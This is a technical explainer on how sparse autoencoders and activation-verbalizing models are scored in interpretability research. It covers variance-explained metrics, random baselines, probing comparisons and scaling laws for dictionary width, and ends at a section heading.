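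The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of total error to total variance, computed after scaling every activation to unit length. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 GPUs raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 0.1. This trend must end eventually because the FVE can't exceed 1. An FVE therefore partly reflects how long the developers chose to train. The amount of data may matter too. The outside team that tested false starting descriptions on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.70 with normal ones, while Anthropic reached 0.75 using five times as many documents.

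Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three tested, had a lower FVE throughout training than Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were similar to each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence that larger models are harder to put into words, because they chose the training budget and settings separately for each model. Despite its lower FVE, the Opus autoencoder also did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained information that the activation should hold.

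### Why the text can be false when the score is high

The FVE measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the verbalizer's input activation from the text, and it can be high even when the text is false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Norway" whenever the passage is about Sweden. The reconstructor learns from examples that "Norway" goes with the activation for Sweden, and rebuilds it correctly. The pair scores well, but the description would mislead anyone who read it.

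Many of the false claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found get a detail wrong but still point to the right subject. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such a claim can help to rebuild the activation because its subject is right. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the passage also raised it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims.

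In Anthropic's autoencoders, further training raised the FVE but left the rate of false claims roughly flat. In the outside team's normal run, the FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 during reinforcement learning, but the share of claims that were plausible as statements about the text fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code, for instance in sentence order or choice of synonyms. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. These tests wouldn't detect the error about Sweden, though, because translating "Norway" into French doesn't change its meaning.

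Claims about what the model is thinking are usually hard to check, unlike claims about the text. One way to test them is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't have this effect.

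For claims that nobody can test this way, they suggest trusting general themes more than specific details. They also suggest giving more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since true claims recurred more often than false ones.

### Models that describe their own activations

Pepper and colleagues also studied how well models of different sizes can describe their own activations in words. They inserted an activation into a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder word, and the model completed the answer. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts the activation into a form the model can process as a word.

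For the comparison by size, they used Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The activations came from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas", one for each of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. They subtracted the average activation over all topics, which leaves mostly what is specific to each topic. A separate program then compared the model's description with reference descriptions of all the topics. The main score, recall@100, is the share of held-out activations for which the right topic was among the 100 closest matches.

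Larger models know more about most topics, so they might score higher without being better at describing their activations. Pepper and colleagues therefore had each model describe the topics directly, without naming them, and treated the score for these descriptions as a ceiling. This score levelled off at an intermediate model size, while the score for describing activations kept rising up to 72 billion parameters, so the gap narrowed. Without a trained adapter, recall@100 was below 2% at every size.

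These results are averages over the middle half of each model's layers. At each model's best layer, recall was lower for the 32-billion-parameter model (32.3%) than for the 14-billion-parameter one (39.9%). The trend therefore depends partly on the choice of layers, and it comes from only four models of one family.

Recall measures how well descriptions retrieve topics, but it is weak evidence of how much of the activation's variance they explain. Narrowing 50,000 topics down to 100 means halving the list about nine times, which takes far less information than rebuilding an activation with thousands of entries. "A yellow tropical fruit" might be enough to find bananas, even if the activation also encodes their taste, their trade and the kind of reply the model is about to write. Recall would be perfect if every description were just specific enough to identify its topic, even if much of the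 activation remained unexplained. Recall also depends on the list, because bananas are harder to find among 50,000 fruits than among 50,000 topics of all kinds.

The rise in recall is compatible with the fall in simulation scores that Bills and colleagues found in 2023. They used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in every subject model, whereas each Qwen model described its own activations, so larger subjects also had larger interpreters. Using one model to describe the activations of all four Qwen models would help show how much of the improvement comes from the better interpreter.

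## Checking that a high score means something

An SAE can score well because it has found the concepts a model uses, but also because the activations are easy to compress, the text is predictable, or a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries contains something useful for almost any purpose. Researchers can run several controls to tell these cases apart, starting with the easiest.

### Principal components

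The control that needs the least compute compares the variance explained by the SAE with the variance explained by the top principal components, using as many components as the SAE has active latents per token. The SAE should explain much more, because it can use different latents for each token while the components stay the same. If it doesn't, its score mostly reflects a few directions along which the activations vary a lot.

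The earlier example that compared formulas on six activations fails this test. Its SAE explained only 95.8% of the variance, while a single principal component explains 99.5%. Heimersheim's k-means clusters, which roughly matched basic SAEs, served as the same kind of baseline.

### Random directions

A tougher baseline is a dictionary as large as the SAE's but with random contents. Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions on the same data as ordinary SAEs, each with part of the SAE held at or near its random starting values:

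- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions to which the latents respond stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the latents' directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides variance explained. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five most relevant latents. Chance is 50%. In causal editing, researchers change latents to make the model believe, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its belief that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at the change and success at leaving everything else alone. The results for layer 12 of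 Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, were:

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

The third test was detection, which scores written descriptions of latents. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

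Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The clearest evidence is from probing, where a dictionary of random directions did almost as well as a trained one when the classifier could use only one latent. With so many latents, some will match a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it looks, because this baseline can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any concept's direction. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a concept, the variance explained fell to 69.1%, though probing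 and editing scores fell much less.

The causal editing scores also need care, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail completely at making the intended change but succeed completely at leaving everything else alone. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. A match between baselines and trained SAEs at these layers is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the test than in the SAEs.

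Of the metrics, variance explained best separated trained SAEs from the baselines. Across the three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, against 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. One way to report this difference is to use the random dictionary (the frozen decoder) as the baseline in the general formula. The frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained and the trained SAE leaves 14.8%, so the trained SAE explains 66% of what random directions miss.

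Comparing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a baseline is informative only if the baseline is a good one. Drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations raised the frozen decoder's score from 43% to 57%. On Llama, one such baseline explained 0% of the variance and classified at chance, which suggests that its training had failed, so beating it would prove nothing. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE, using several random seeds where possible, and comparing each metric separately.

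### A network that has learned nothing

Even an SAE that beats random dictionaries may be capturing structure in the text rather than in the model's learned computation. To test for this, researchers repeat the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on several layers of each model, then used Llama-3.1-70B to describe 100 latents per SAE and complete the fuzzing test. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of each input token, so that a word never had the same representation twice.

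For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the control's stayed near chance. In most settings, the random networks' variance explained was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random networks' descriptions scored noticeably worse than the trained networks', but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

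Fuzzing scores rose with model size in the random networks as well as in the trained ones, so a higher score for a larger model is not good evidence that it has learned concepts that are easier to describe. Heap and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries caused the rise, because they grew with the models and wider dictionaries may have more specific latents.

Random networks can score this well because they still receive real text. A given word always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers don't erase the differences between words. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, but they don't show anything the model has learned.

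Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but it stayed low in random networks. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

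The result may not apply to all data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way most words are. They also stress that their results don't show that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned.

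Retraining the SAE from a different random seed can also expose the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also got high detection scores, but their latents didn't recur across seeds. Many latents don't recur in trained models either. Chanin cites a study in which SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their latents.

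### Activations whose features are known

None of these controls shows how many of the model's concepts an SAE has missed. Researchers can count the missed concepts only if they already know what the model's concepts are, so they use artificial activations or models trained on board games.

Korznikov and colleagues ran an artificial test that most SAE designs failed, and an easier version in which all 3,200 directions were equally common. In the easier version, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these, BatchTopK, recovered just 3 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. But on Gemma's real activations, frozen versions of TopK came as close to the trained version as frozen versions of the other designs did to theirs, so TopK's success may be specific to simple data.

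Better training can also help on such data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes an algorithm that recovered nearly all of 4,096 features from activations that each combined three of them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together more often than chance, and others occur only when a more general feature does, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real models probably have more concepts than any SAE has latents.

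In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but were poor at recovering features. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, apparently by using accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, recovered features best despite poor reconstructions.

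Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran their four designs on the same benchmark. In this table, recovery is the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest latent, averaged over all true directions, with 20 active latents:

| Design | Variance explained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 |
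| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 |

In this experiment, the designs that explained more variance also recovered the features better, and Matryoshka came last on both measures. The two teams used different training settings and measured recovery differently, which may be why their results disagree. So reconstruction scores can rank SAEs correctly in one set of designs and wrongly in another. In both experiments, an SAE could explain most of the variance even though its latents matched the true features poorly.

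Board games are useful for testing interpretations because a network can learn features by itself that researchers already know. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained linear probes (classifiers that read a concept from a weighted sum of an activation's entries) to identify the state of the board. Baldwin then used the probes' directions to edit the model's activations, and the model produced legal moves for the edited board almost every time. The model therefore represents the board state as directions and uses them to predict moves.

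According to *Research Report*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, an SAE recovered only 9 of 180 features of the board state in OthelloGPT. The author described this as a demonstration with a sample size of one. Readers replied that the SAE might have had too little training, and questioned whether single squares were the model's natural features. A low count can therefore mean either that the SAE missed the model's features or that the researcher's list was wrong. By contrast, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found that SAEs gave a more robust and better separated picture of OthelloGPT's compositional features than linear probes did.

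### Text unlike the training text

An SAE trained on one kind of text, such as web pages, should still work on another, such as chat transcripts, if it has learned the model's concepts. It will do worse if it has mostly learned which activations are common on web pages.

A lower score on chat doesn't prove this, because the activations may vary less there, as with the French court rulings in the toy example. A report should therefore include the raw error and the variance for both kinds of text.

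Training a second SAE of the same size on chat shows more clearly why the original scores lower there. If the second SAE explains 80% of the variance on chat and the original explains 60%, the gap comes from the text the original was trained on. If both explain 60%, chat activations are probably harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of that size. It also helps to score ordinary words separately from the markers that open each speaker's turn, since web pages seldom contain these markers and they could account for much of the difference.

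Good reconstruction on new text doesn't guarantee that individual latents keep their meaning there. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then testing them on prompts that differed in kind from the training examples. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than linear probes on the original activations. This was surprising, because a latent that represents harmful intent in general should carry over to new prompts better than a probe fitted to particular examples.

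### Usefulness on a task

Smith and colleagues' experiment also tested usefulness. This is the most demanding control because the SAE must beat the best simple method on a real task. For detecting a concept, that method is usually a linear probe.

An SAE's latents contain no information that a probe lacks, since the SAE computes them from the same activation that the probe takes as input. They could still help when training examples are few or mislabelled, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with scarce data, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average across datasets, logistic regression on the activations beat the SAE classifiers in all three settings.

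SAEs won on some individual datasets, but when Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE classifiers to a combination of other methods, the results didn't consistently improve. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, until simple alternatives achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say this happened repeatedly, although they had wanted SAEs to win. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the earlier studies that reported successes each examined a single example in detail, and their comparisons varied in rigour.

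SAEs can do worse than probes even when every feature is a direction, so the gap between them on language models isn't necessarily due to how the models represent concepts. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, which were built this way, logistic regression detected features with an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

Probes need a named concept and labelled examples of it, while SAEs need neither. These tests supply both, which gives probes an advantage they don't always have in practice. An SAE that loses to a probe is the wrong tool for detecting a known concept, but it may still be useful for finding unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues say that SAEs may help with other tasks.

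### Do reconstruction scores still matter?

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. After negative results in 2025, the team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Its members and others who agree argue that reconstruction scores no longer measure what interpretability is meant to achieve. SAE designs kept improving on these scores, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The team now wants to judge methods by their results on tasks instead.

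Task-based metrics aren't necessarily a better guide, though. Chanin's audit found that no metric in SAEBench separated SAEs as clearly as squared error. When he compared four similar SAE designs, with three training runs of each, only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. One task-based metric, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary of artificial features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on that metric and another task-based one can also get worse as training continues.

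Other researchers defend trying to explain as much of the network as possible, because the unexplained part may contain what they are looking for. A probe can detect deception only if someone thought to look for it and had examples of it. To claim that a model has no hidden goal, researchers need to account for everything in the model that could represent one. The OthelloGPT result suggests that SAEs may be far from providing such an account, and *Research Report* says that they may miss a large majority of a language model's interesting features.

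This argument supports measuring coverage, but it gives weaker support for using variance explained as the measure. Suppose a concept is active on one token in 10,000 and contributes as much squared length there as the average token's entire variance. It accounts for 0.01% of the total variance, so an SAE that explains 99.9% could miss ten such concepts entirely. Rare concepts were also the ones that SAEs missed in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. An SAE with a high score can therefore still be missing something important, although a low score is enough to show that something important is missing.

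Probing for many known concepts at once measures coverage more directly. SAEBench has a version with 113 datasets, which Chanin found to be the most reliable of the metrics he audited. But an SAE can score almost perfectly on this kind of test even when its latents only partly match the true directions. In his artificial version, classifiers using up to 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the average similarity between an SAE's latents and their matching true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

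## How the explained fraction grows with dictionary width, and why larger models need wider dictionaries

When a dictionary leaves too much of an activation unexplained, the obvious remedy is to train a wider one. To predict how much this would help, researchers fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the errors of SAEs they have already trained. The curve also estimates the error at unlimited width, but the data usually leave that estimate uncertain.

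### Fitting a curve to the error

The usual curve for a dictionary with n latents is:

**L(n) = B + A·n^(−w)**

L is the fraction of variance unexplained. B is the lowest value L can approach as the dictionary widens, A sets the size of the part that extra width can remove, and the exponent w sets how fast that part shrinks. The fit takes four steps.

1. Choose a subject model, a layer, a test text and a number of active latents k, and keep them fixed.
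2. Train SAEs at several widths, each a constant factor wider than the last. The curve has three unknowns, so two widths can't reveal a floor.
3. Train each SAE until its error stops improving. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens this takes grows roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens.
4. Fit B, A and w, then refit without the widest SAE and check whether the curve predicts its error.

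With three evenly spaced widths, the floor follows from simple algebra. Each step in width shrinks L − B by the same factor, so (L₂ − B)² = (L₁ − B)(L₃ − B), which gives:

**B = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) ÷ (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)**

Suppose SAEs with 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million latents have errors of 0.500, 0.347 and 0.257. The fitted floor is then 0.13 and the exponent is 0.23. If the last error were 0.005 higher, the floor would be 0.16, and if it were 0.005 lower, the floor would be 0.10. More widths and repeated training runs make the estimate less sensitive to such small changes, but few studies have the compute for many of either.

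Skipping the third step can lead to the false conclusion that there is a floor. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with an average of 32 active latents. The table shows the best variance explained at two training budgets.

| Dictionary width | 128 million activations | 1.28 billion activations |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 63.9% | 65.3% |
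| 32k | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| 64k | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128k | 67.3% | 72.0% |

Going from 32k to 128k latents raises the explained fraction by 3.9 percentage points on the larger training budget but only 1.2 on the smaller one, where the wide dictionaries had not trained for long enough. The smaller gain is therefore not a sign that the SAEs were close to a ceiling.

Koriagin and colleagues therefore fitted a law with separate terms for width and data:

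**variance explained = 0.760 − 0.328·D^(−0.486) − 0.440·N^(−0.477)**

The coefficients match the reported scores if D is the width in thousands of latents and N is the effective number of training activations in millions, with repeated activations counting for less than new ones. The data term lowers the score by about 4.3 percentage points at 128 million activations and 1.4 at 1.28 billion. More passes over the same activations only partly substitute for new ones, because an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. At the largest budget, the number of distinct activations needed to get close to the best score roughly doubled each time the width doubled.

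The fitted ceiling of 76%, or an error floor of 0.24, is extrapolated from a best observed score of 72%, and each SAE in the main experiment was trained only once. At the larger budget, the three widest SAEs had errors of 0.3190, 0.2970 and 0.2803. The three-point formula gives a floor of 0.23 for these, but changing the last error by 0.001 moves the floor to 0.21 or 0.24.

### OpenAI's law for GPT-4

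The best-known fit of this kind covers width and k together. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 to convergence and found that their errors followed:

**L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)**

The second term doesn't contain n, so it is the floor, the error that remains however many latents the dictionary has. For any fixed k, the law reduces to the simple curve, a power law in n plus a constant. At k = 128, where ln k is 4.85, it becomes L(n) = 2.14·n^(−0.22) + 0.18. Increasing the number of latents from 131,072 to 16.8 million reduces the first term from 0.16 to 0.05 and the total error from 0.34 to 0.23.

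| k | Width exponent | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Extra width helps more when more latents can be active. To halve the removable part of the error, a dictionary has to be about 71 times wider at k = 32, but only 23 times wider at k = 128. Returns are still small at the widths OpenAI reached. At k = 128, lowering the error from 0.23 to 0.20 would take about 800 million latents, according to the law.

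The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of about that size but left it out of the series because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. They also limit the law to values of k far below the number of entries in the activation.

### What a fitted floor can show

The same paper contains another fit with a very different floor. For SAEs trained to the lowest error that a given amount of compute could buy, Gao and colleagues fitted:

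**L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)**

C is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. The floor of 0.09 is half the 0.18 that the joint law gives at k = 128. Unlimited compute would allow unlimited width and full training, so both curves should approach the same limit at the same k. A different k can't explain the gap, because the joint law's floor falls so slowly as k grows that it would reach 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000.

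The curves differ because they come from different sets of SAEs. The compute series includes far wider dictionaries whose training stopped early, while the joint law is based on narrower ones trained to convergence. In both cases, the floor is the error left over once the exponent is fitted. A shallow exponent implies that the error can still fall a long way, so the floor is low.

The true limit may well be zero. Gao and colleagues at first expected no floor, since an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly, but their fits were much worse without one. They suggest that some components of the activations have less structure than others, and that the error on those components falls more slowly. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on random noise vectors with 768 entries, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The exponent was 0.04 for the noise and about 0.26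 for GPT-2 small.

An error that falls as n^(−0.04) drops by only 9% when the dictionary becomes ten times wider. Halving it would take about 33 million times as many latents, so over any range that researchers can test it looks constant. The three errors in the earlier example come from a formula of this sort, with no floor at all:

L(n) = 0.3·(n/10,000)^(−0.26) + 0.2·(n/10,000)^(−0.04)

The three-point fit nevertheless gave a floor of 0.13. With a trillion latents, the formula gives an error of 0.10, which is below that floor.

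A fitted floor is therefore good evidence that the error is falling more slowly than a plain power law would predict, and that a moderately wider dictionary won't remove most of the remaining error, but it gives little reason to think that no dictionary could. Finding out what the remaining error consists of requires examining the error itself.

A floor or exponent from one layer may not hold at another. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. At k = 50, the width exponent was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through both models. OpenAI studied GPT-4 at the same depth, and its law gives an exponent of 0.18 for k = 50, within about 0.03 of the Gemma peak. If GPT-4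 follows the same pattern, OpenAI's exponent describes a layer where extra width helps more than it does in the middle of the model. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six of the 68 Gemma layers, because most layers had SAEs of just two widths.

### A power law from feature frequencies

One explanation for the power law starts from how often features occur. A feature here is a concept that the subject model represents, whether or not any latent corresponds to it. Suppose that:

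- every feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others;
- every feature adds the same squared length to an activation when it is present;
- the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant;
- an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features and reconstructs them perfectly.

The unexplained variance then comes from the features ranked below N. Their total frequency is approximately:

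∫ x^(−(1+a)) dx from N to infinity = N^(−a) ÷ a

The total variance over all features is constant, so the unexplained share falls as N^(−a). Halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many latents, or about 10 times as many if a is 0.3 and 32 times as many if a is 0.2. If a is 0.3, the 1,000 most common features account for about 89% of the variance, and the next 9,000 add only another 5 percentage points.

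In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) build a more general model from this derivation. To support the assumption about order, they cite an Anthropic study which found that SAEs learn latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur.

The derivation omits the floor that OpenAI's measurements show. It also gives the same exponent for every k, whereas the exponent in OpenAI's law rises from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.28 at k = 512, so a measured width exponent is not a direct estimate of a. When only a few latents may be active, stronger features on the same token can use up the limit, leaving a rare feature unreconstructed even though the dictionary has a latent for it.

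### Features that absorb many latents

The assumption that one latent reconstructs a feature perfectly may also be wrong, because some features seem to need several dimensions. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Michaud and colleagues study how scaling changes when features form such curved or many-dimensional shapes, called feature manifolds.

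Two latents are enough to span the plane of a circle if they can take negative values, and four are enough if they can't. But an SAE can also tile the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. Each extra latent lowers the training loss a little, so a wide SAE might keep adding latents to one common manifold and never learn rarer features.

Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles to each other. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is then:

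**total loss = Σᵢ pᵢ·L(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to N**

For features that can absorb latents indefinitely, they assume L(n) = n^(−b). A small b means that the loss falls slowly and that there is always a little more to gain. One more latent on a feature that already has n of them saves about b·pᵢ·n^(−(1+b)). The best allocation makes this saving equal for all the features it covers, which gives:

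nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) ∝ i^(−(1+a)/(1+b))

If b is greater than a, this declines slowly enough with i that added latents keep going to new features. If b is less than a, it declines so steeply that the most common features take a fixed share of the latents, however many latents the dictionary has.

| | Number of features learned grows as | Loss falls as |
|---|---|---|
| b greater than a | N | N^(−a) |
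| b less than a | N^((1+b)/(1+a)) | N^(−b) |

For example, suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.1. Increasing the dictionary from 1 million latents to 100 million lowers the loss by 37%, but the number of features learned rises only about 29-fold, so the number of features per latent falls by more than two-thirds.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold with a small b, and every other feature needed just one latent. With a = 0.5, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

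You couldn't see the problem in the scaling curve, because the loss follows a power law in both cases. An exponent of 0.2 could mean that a is 0.2 and the SAE is steadily learning rarer features, or that b is 0.2 and the SAE is mostly refining common ones.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on a and b, and neither is known. To estimate b, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a b of about 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. But every point in these tests was the same distance from the centre, which represents a feature whose strength never varies. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider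 varying strength more realistic, and say this result is probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't harm real SAEs.

The evidence on a is weaker. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active. On logarithmic axes, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, so they suggest that a might be about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + a), so a would be negative and b could not be less than a. Both estimates of a are uncertain, because tiling would itself change how often latents are active.

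A more direct check is to look for latents that point in almost the same direction, as neighbouring latents should if they tile a low-dimensional manifold. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, these neighbours were never active. In SAEs for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these may just be duplicates, so the results don't settle whether SAE latents tile manifolds.

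Zaher and colleagues add evidence that curved shapes slow the gains from width, whether or not tiling occurs. They trained SAEs with k = 32 and widths from 256 to 4,096 on 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying curvature. Among manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the largest width, accounting for 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for the number of dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly, as expected, since 32 latents can be active and the data have at most 16 dimensions.

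In Gemma 2 9B, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in width exponents between layers. Measures of shape also predicted the exponents of held-out layers better than depth alone did. But curvature and dimension rise and fall together across real layers, and Gemma Scope's wider SAEs had different training budgets from its narrower ones. The results are therefore consistent with geometry limiting real SAEs, but don't prove it. They also don't show that latents concentrate on common features, because the study didn't count which features the SAEs had learned.

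### Larger subject models

All these fits keep the subject model fixed. Gao and colleagues studied a series of GPT-4-like models at k = 32, from one with about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute up to GPT-4 itself. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their width exponent was worse, so each extra latent helped less.

The larger model's worse exponent makes the gap in required dictionary width grow as the error target gets stricter. Suppose a small model has an exponent of 0.3 and a large one an exponent of 0.2, both have the same error at 10,000 latents, and neither has an error floor. To halve the error, the small model needs about 100,000 latents and the large one 320,000. To quarter it, they need about 1 million and 10 million. No fixed ratio of dictionary width to model size could therefore give both models the same error at both targets.

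More recently, Koriagin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Using dictionaries of 32k latents and k = 32, they explained 79.6% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B, but only 74.3% in a comparable layer of Qwen3-8B. They used one width for each model, so their result shows that the larger model has a higher error, but not whether it has a worse exponent. The research log *Your SAE looks solved* found the opposite, so the result probably depends on the model family and the measurement protocol.

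Comparing exponents across model families doesn't help much either. At the same relative depth, Gemma 2's exponents were slightly worse than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 is far larger, which would suggest clearly better exponents for Gemma. But the SAEs had a different design, and Zaher and colleagues used fits without a floor, which make exponents look shallower than they are. OpenAI's series remains the best evidence of the trend because its models differ mainly in size.

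### Do larger models represent more rare features?

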